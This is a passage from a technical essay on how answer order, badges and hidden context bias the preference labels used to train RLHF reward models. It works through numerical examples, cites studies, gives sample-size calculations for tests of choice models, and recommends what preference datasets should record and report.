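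Suppose response a's true score is 1 higher than b's, and being shown first adds 1 to the log-odds that a response is chosen. Raters then choose a 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. If the lab randomises the order but doesn't record it, a is preferred in 69% of the pooled labels, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. With an order effect of 3, it would learn a gap of only 0.20.

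In a single pair, this shrinkage leaves the better response ahead. Rankings can go wrong when order matters more for some pairs than for others. In the following invented example, order affects only the comparison of a with c, where a wins 90% of the time when first and 20% when second:

| Comparison | Share without order effects | Pooled share, order randomised |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 60% |
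| a over c | 70% | 55% |
| b over c | 80% | 80% |

The reward model has to fit all three comparisons with one score per response. If the pairs are equally common, the response with the most wins gets the highest score. With 100 labels per pair and no order effects, a would win 130 times and b 120 times. With order effects, a wins 115 times and b still wins 120. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although 60% of raters prefer a to b in either order.

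Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result behind this example. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. When there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. The theorem assumes that presentation order doesn't matter, but we can still apply it to pooled labels if the order was randomised, by treating order as part of the hidden context.

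An unevenly placed badge does more damage than a random order. Suppose raters are indifferent between answers with and without citations, and a badge adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing an answer. If the badge is on the cited answer in 80% of pairs and on the other answer in the rest, cited answers win 64% of the time. The reward model then learns a preference for citations of 0.57 log-odds that raters don't have, and the assistant learns to add citations.

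Testing the model on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the mistake if the lab collected them the same way. A model that always picked the cited answer would agree with 64% of those labels, but with 50% of labels collected without badges.

### How much damage wrong labels do

Wu measured the effect of wrong labels by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a randomly selected share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The reward margin is how far a model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, on average. This margin halved with 16.3% wrong labels in a model with 86 million parameters, and with 32.6% in a model with 2 billion.

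Accuracy on the untouched test labels fell only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

This is roughly what we should expect from random swaps, which pull every share toward 50% without changing which response is ahead. For example, swapping 16.3% of labels turns a 90% share into 77% and cuts the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.21. But accuracy also misses some real changes. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model disagreed with the same model trained on clean labels on about 20% of test pairs.

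The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on the margins of the pairs affected. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the signal remained. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins removed nearly all of it, and the smaller model then disagreed with its counterpart trained on clean labels on 40% of pairs. This is worrying because a small boost from presentation is most likely to decide a close comparison.

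The experiment probably overstates the harm from order effects. Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, while a randomised order would only make the labels on close comparisons more random. A badge that usually appears on the weaker response would have an effect closer to that reversal.

Wu could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several models trained on swapped labels with several trained on the originals. Labs rarely have labels they know to be clean, but a small set collected under controlled displays could serve this purpose, at least for errors that the display causes.

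### Record the question and the display

HH-RLHF itself shows what can happen when training ignores the question. For about half of its pairs, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer:

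| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, question not given to the model | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined labels. The lower share for the combined labels correctly indicates that something is missing. In another version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the rate of choosing harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness.

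However, the method can't identify what is missing. Two different questions, two groups of raters or a strong order effect could each widen the range of scores. If the lab has recorded which question raters answered, it can train a separate model for each question.

Many datasets lack this kind of record. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, and often a timestamp. Rater identifiers are less dependable, and logs of which tasks went to which raters are often missing. They are concerned that stress during annotation might shift raters' choices, though this hypothesis has no direct evidence so far. They also point out that collecting more labels won't average out an influence that pushes labels in the same direction for a long time, and this applies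 to displays too.

### What each design adds

*Collectors should randomise the order of the options and record it.* In the first example, the log-odds of choosing a are 2 when a comes first and 0 when b does. Their midpoint is 1, the true gap, so a Bradley–Terry model with an order term recovers it. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends this "home-field advantage" model to other recorded features of a comparison, so a badge could have its own term. These terms work only if the display shifts the log-odds as the model assumes. If it doesn't, the two orders give a range for the unframed share rather than a single number.

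Labs should also test reward models in both orders. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order lowered one model's benchmark score from 75.8 to 29.6. Kirin likewise recommends scoring every pair in both orders.

*Show some raters the same pair twice.* A rater who changes their answer when the order changes may be following the order, or may simply be inconsistent. To tell these apart, the lab can bring raters back after a few days and show half of them the same order again and the other half the reverse. Suppose a rater chooses a with probability s when a comes first and t when b comes first, independently each time. If half of the first showings had each order, then

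chance of switching when the order changes − chance of switching when it doesn't = (s − t)².

A square is never negative, so leaning toward the last response raises this difference just as much as leaning toward the first. The two leanings can cancel out in pooled shares. In the earlier example where response a won 60% of the time in both orders, 40 raters in 100 always picked the first response and 40 always picked the last. If the raters repeated the comparison, 80% would switch their choice when the order changed and none would switch when it stayed the same.

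Repeated comparisons still don't show what a rater who follows the frame would choose without it. The calculation also assumes that raters don't remember their first answer and that seeing one order doesn't affect their choice in the other.

*Data collection should include displays with no badges and displays with a badge on every option.* The displays without badges give the unframed share directly. The fully badged displays further test FRUM and show whether the badges' effects cancel out, which matters for an interface that attaches an AI-written critique to every response, for instance.

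### Three responses with one badge

A lab has to show one response first, but if it shows three, the choice between the other two is informative under F-Luce.

Suppose only c has the frame. The total weight on the screen is the same for a and b, so it cancels when we divide their shares:

p(a, {c}) / p(b, {c}) = u(a) / u(b).

Framing a instead gives the ratio of u(b) to u(c), and framing b gives the ratio of u(a) to u(c). Any two of these ratios fix all three unframed weights, apart from their scale. Here are the one-badge displays from the earlier F-Luce example:

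| Framed response | a | b | c | Ratio of the two unframed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 25% | 15% | 60% | a to b = 5/3 |
| a | 60% | 24% | 16% | b to c = 3/2 |
| b | 40% | 44% | 16% | a to c = 5/2 |

The weights must be in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, which gives unframed shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. These match the shares in the display without badges, which we didn't use to find the weights. In the display where a is framed, a's share is 2.5 times b's, so a's framed weight is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75 and its boost is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

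Both of Cheung and Masatlioglu's results on recovering the weights start from the unframed display. The derivation here follows from their formula but needs only the one-badge displays.

Because two ratios are enough, the third provides a test. Under F-Luce,

[p(a, {c}) / p(b, {c})] × [p(b, {a}) / p(c, {a})] × [p(c, {b}) / p(a, {b})] = 1.

In the example, this is 5/3 × 3/2 × 2/5 = 1. The calculated boosts must also be zero or more.

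A lab should check both conditions, because data can meet the first and still give a wrong estimate. In the earlier example of favourite pets, a badge on "feline" left "dog" with 50% and cut "cat" from 25% to 5%. Suppose a badge on "cat" also leaves "dog" with 50% and cuts "feline" to 5%, and a badge on "dog" changes nothing. The product is then 10 × 1 × 1/10 = 1, so the data meet the first condition. But the method estimates that "dog" has ten times the weight of either other word, which gives it an unframed share of 83% instead of 50%. The data fail the second condition, because the calculated boost for "dog" is negative.

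If the badge on "dog" instead raised its share to 90% and left "cat" and "feline" with 5% each, the data would pass both tests and the estimate would still be 83%. Labs should therefore include a display without badges if they can produce one.

When the frame is first position, the other two responses still appear in some order. If appearing second rather than third multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, the lab can cancel that factor by showing the two responses in both orders and averaging the logarithms of the two ratios. Three responses also take longer to read than two, which could make order effects stronger.

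### How many labels the tests need

In the example that refuted FRUM, a's share fell from 70% with no badges to 45% with a badge on b or c alone, and to 10% with badges on both. These shares give y(a, ∅) = −0.10. A lab has to estimate them from a sample.

Suppose different raters see each display, with n labels per display. The variance of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four shares, divided by n:

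(0.21 + 0.2475 + 0.2475 + 0.09) / n = 0.795 / n.

For an 80% chance of detecting the violation with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the lab needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.795 / 0.10² ≈ 490.

| Violation to detect | Labels per display | Displays | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| y(a, ∅) = −0.10 | 490 | 4 | nearly 2,000 |
| y(a, ∅) = −0.05 | 2,060 | 4 | about 8,200 |
| A violation of 0.10 in any of the model's inequalities | 1,040 | 8 | about 8,300 |

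The second row assumes that a's share when b and c both have badges is 15% instead of 10%. The third row applies a simple correction for running many tests at once. Three responses give 24 inequalities, but six only require that a share of choices not be negative, so 18 need testing.

These totals are for one prompt and assume that the labels are independent. If each rater labels 20 prompts and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the lab needs almost twice as many labels.

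A lab can spread the labels over many prompts instead. If FRUM holds for every prompt, y(a, ∅) is at least zero for each of them, so its average is too. A clearly negative average refutes the model for at least one prompt. With about 490 prompts and one label per prompt on each of the four displays, the lab could detect an average violation of −0.10. Pooling requires no extra labelling if the lab wanted labels on all those prompts anyway.

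The pooled test is weaker because positive and negative values can cancel. If y(a, ∅) is −0.10 for half of the prompts and +0.10 for the other half, the average is zero and the pooled test cannot detect the problem with any number of labels. The lab also has to decide which response to call a for each prompt before it sees any labels. Otherwise it could produce a negative average by choosing whichever response happened to have the lowest estimate.

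The product test of F-Luce isn't valid on data pooled across prompts, because averaging the shares doesn't preserve their ratios. The three-response example above fits F-Luce exactly, and so does a second prompt with shares of 20%, 30% and 50% on every display, but the product calculated from their average shares is 0.90. The lab therefore has to estimate separate weights for each prompt.

The product test also needs a lot of data. With 500 labels on each of the three displays in the example, it would reject F-Luce at the 5% level only if the product were above about 1.6 or below about 0.6. The estimated score gap between a and b, 0.51, would have a standard error of 0.15.

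Testing each inequality separately is simple but inefficient. A joint test measures how far the observed shares are from the nearest shares the model allows, and checks whether sampling error could explain that distance. Kitamura and Stoye's *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016, published in *Econometrica* in 2018) is the standard reference for testing classical random utility this way. The same approach should work for FRUM, which is a restricted form of classical random utility.

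### What search engines learned from clicks

Search engines have a similar problem with clicks, because people click on results near the top of the page partly for their position. The usual solution, the examination model, assumes that

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that the document is relevant.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition under which clicks determine relevance. It uses a graph with a point for each position on the page and a line between two positions if at least one document has appeared in both for the same query. Clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect every position to every other, directly or through other positions. If the third position has no lines, for example, its low click rate could mean that few users look there or that the documents there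 are poor.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show that the same condition applies when the log-odds of a click are a position effect plus a document score. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model with a display term, so we can apply the argument to badges. Suppose a lab puts a badge on every answer that an expert has checked and on no others. If we lower the score of every checked answer by 1 and raise the effect of the badge by 1, every predicted probability stays the same. The lab therefore can't tell from the labels whether raters like the checked answers or the badge. To connect the two groups, it has to show some checked answers without the badge.

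Hager and colleagues prove that similar, rather than identical, documents in different positions can provide the connection, as long as the model gives similar documents similar scores. A reward model does this to some extent, but relying on it would be risky in the badge example, because a checked answer and an unchecked one can be almost indistinguishable to the model while differing in accuracy. The model would then attribute raters' preference for accurate answers to the badge.

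Chen and colleagues also suggest two ways to repair disconnected data. One is to swap a few documents between positions, choosing documents that users are likely to see and click because these give the most precise comparison. The other is to merge two positions by assuming they get equal attention, which requires no new data but can introduce errors.

They warn that recording more kinds of display makes a disconnected graph more likely. In the extreme case, every item has its own display, and a model can explain all the clicks by the displays alone. A lab should therefore record many features of the display but include only a few in its model.

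Randomising the order of answers is worthwhile even for a lab that models the display. Hager and colleagues found that putting better documents in better positions causes no bias if the model describes users correctly. Otherwise, the bias can grow, particularly when the model's errors are related to where the documents appear. In preference labelling, this could happen if a stronger assistant's answers usually came first. Any error in the model's order term would then affect that assistant's scores more than its competitor's. Randomising the order would make the error affect both about equally.

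Showing a pair in both orders connects the two positions, which lets a lab estimate a single score gap under the additive model, although FRUM still allows a range. It doesn't confirm the additive model's assumption that position has the same effect on every response.

### What a dataset should report

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe preference labels as closer to survey measurements than to observations of stable preferences, and survey researchers normally publish their questions and methods. For each label, a preference dataset should include the order of the responses, any badges or critiques on the screen, the exact question, an anonymous rater identifier, and the rater's original answer before it was reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". It should also state how the lab decided which display each rater saw, because a recorded order is much less useful if the stronger response usually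 came first.

Other people can use the original answers to find mistakes in processing. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months after release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

For the whole dataset, the lab should report the share of choices under each display, how often raters agreed with themselves when the order changed and when it didn't, and the results of any tests of the model. Averages can hide large differences, so these figures are also worth breaking down by question and type of prompt where there are enough labels.

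When the data and the model do not determine an unframed share, the lab should report the range of possible values. With 500 labels in each order, extending each end by two standard errors widens the 10–70% range to about 7–74%. If the lab also reports a single estimate, such as 25%, 34% or 40%, it should state the assumption about frame-followers used to calculate it.

The lab can also estimate ranges for displays it never tried. Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, develop such bounds for choices in unobserved situations without assuming a particular distribution of preferences.

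A reward model still needs a score for each response, so the lab must decide how to handle a wide range. If the whole range is above or below 50%, only the size of the gap is uncertain. If the range includes 50%, the lab could leave the pair out, treat it as a tie, or train one reward model on each end of the range. If both models rank the same response higher, the unresolved share doesn't affect the ranking. The lab can then spend its more expensive labels, such as those from displays with three responses, on the comparisons where the two models' rankings differ.
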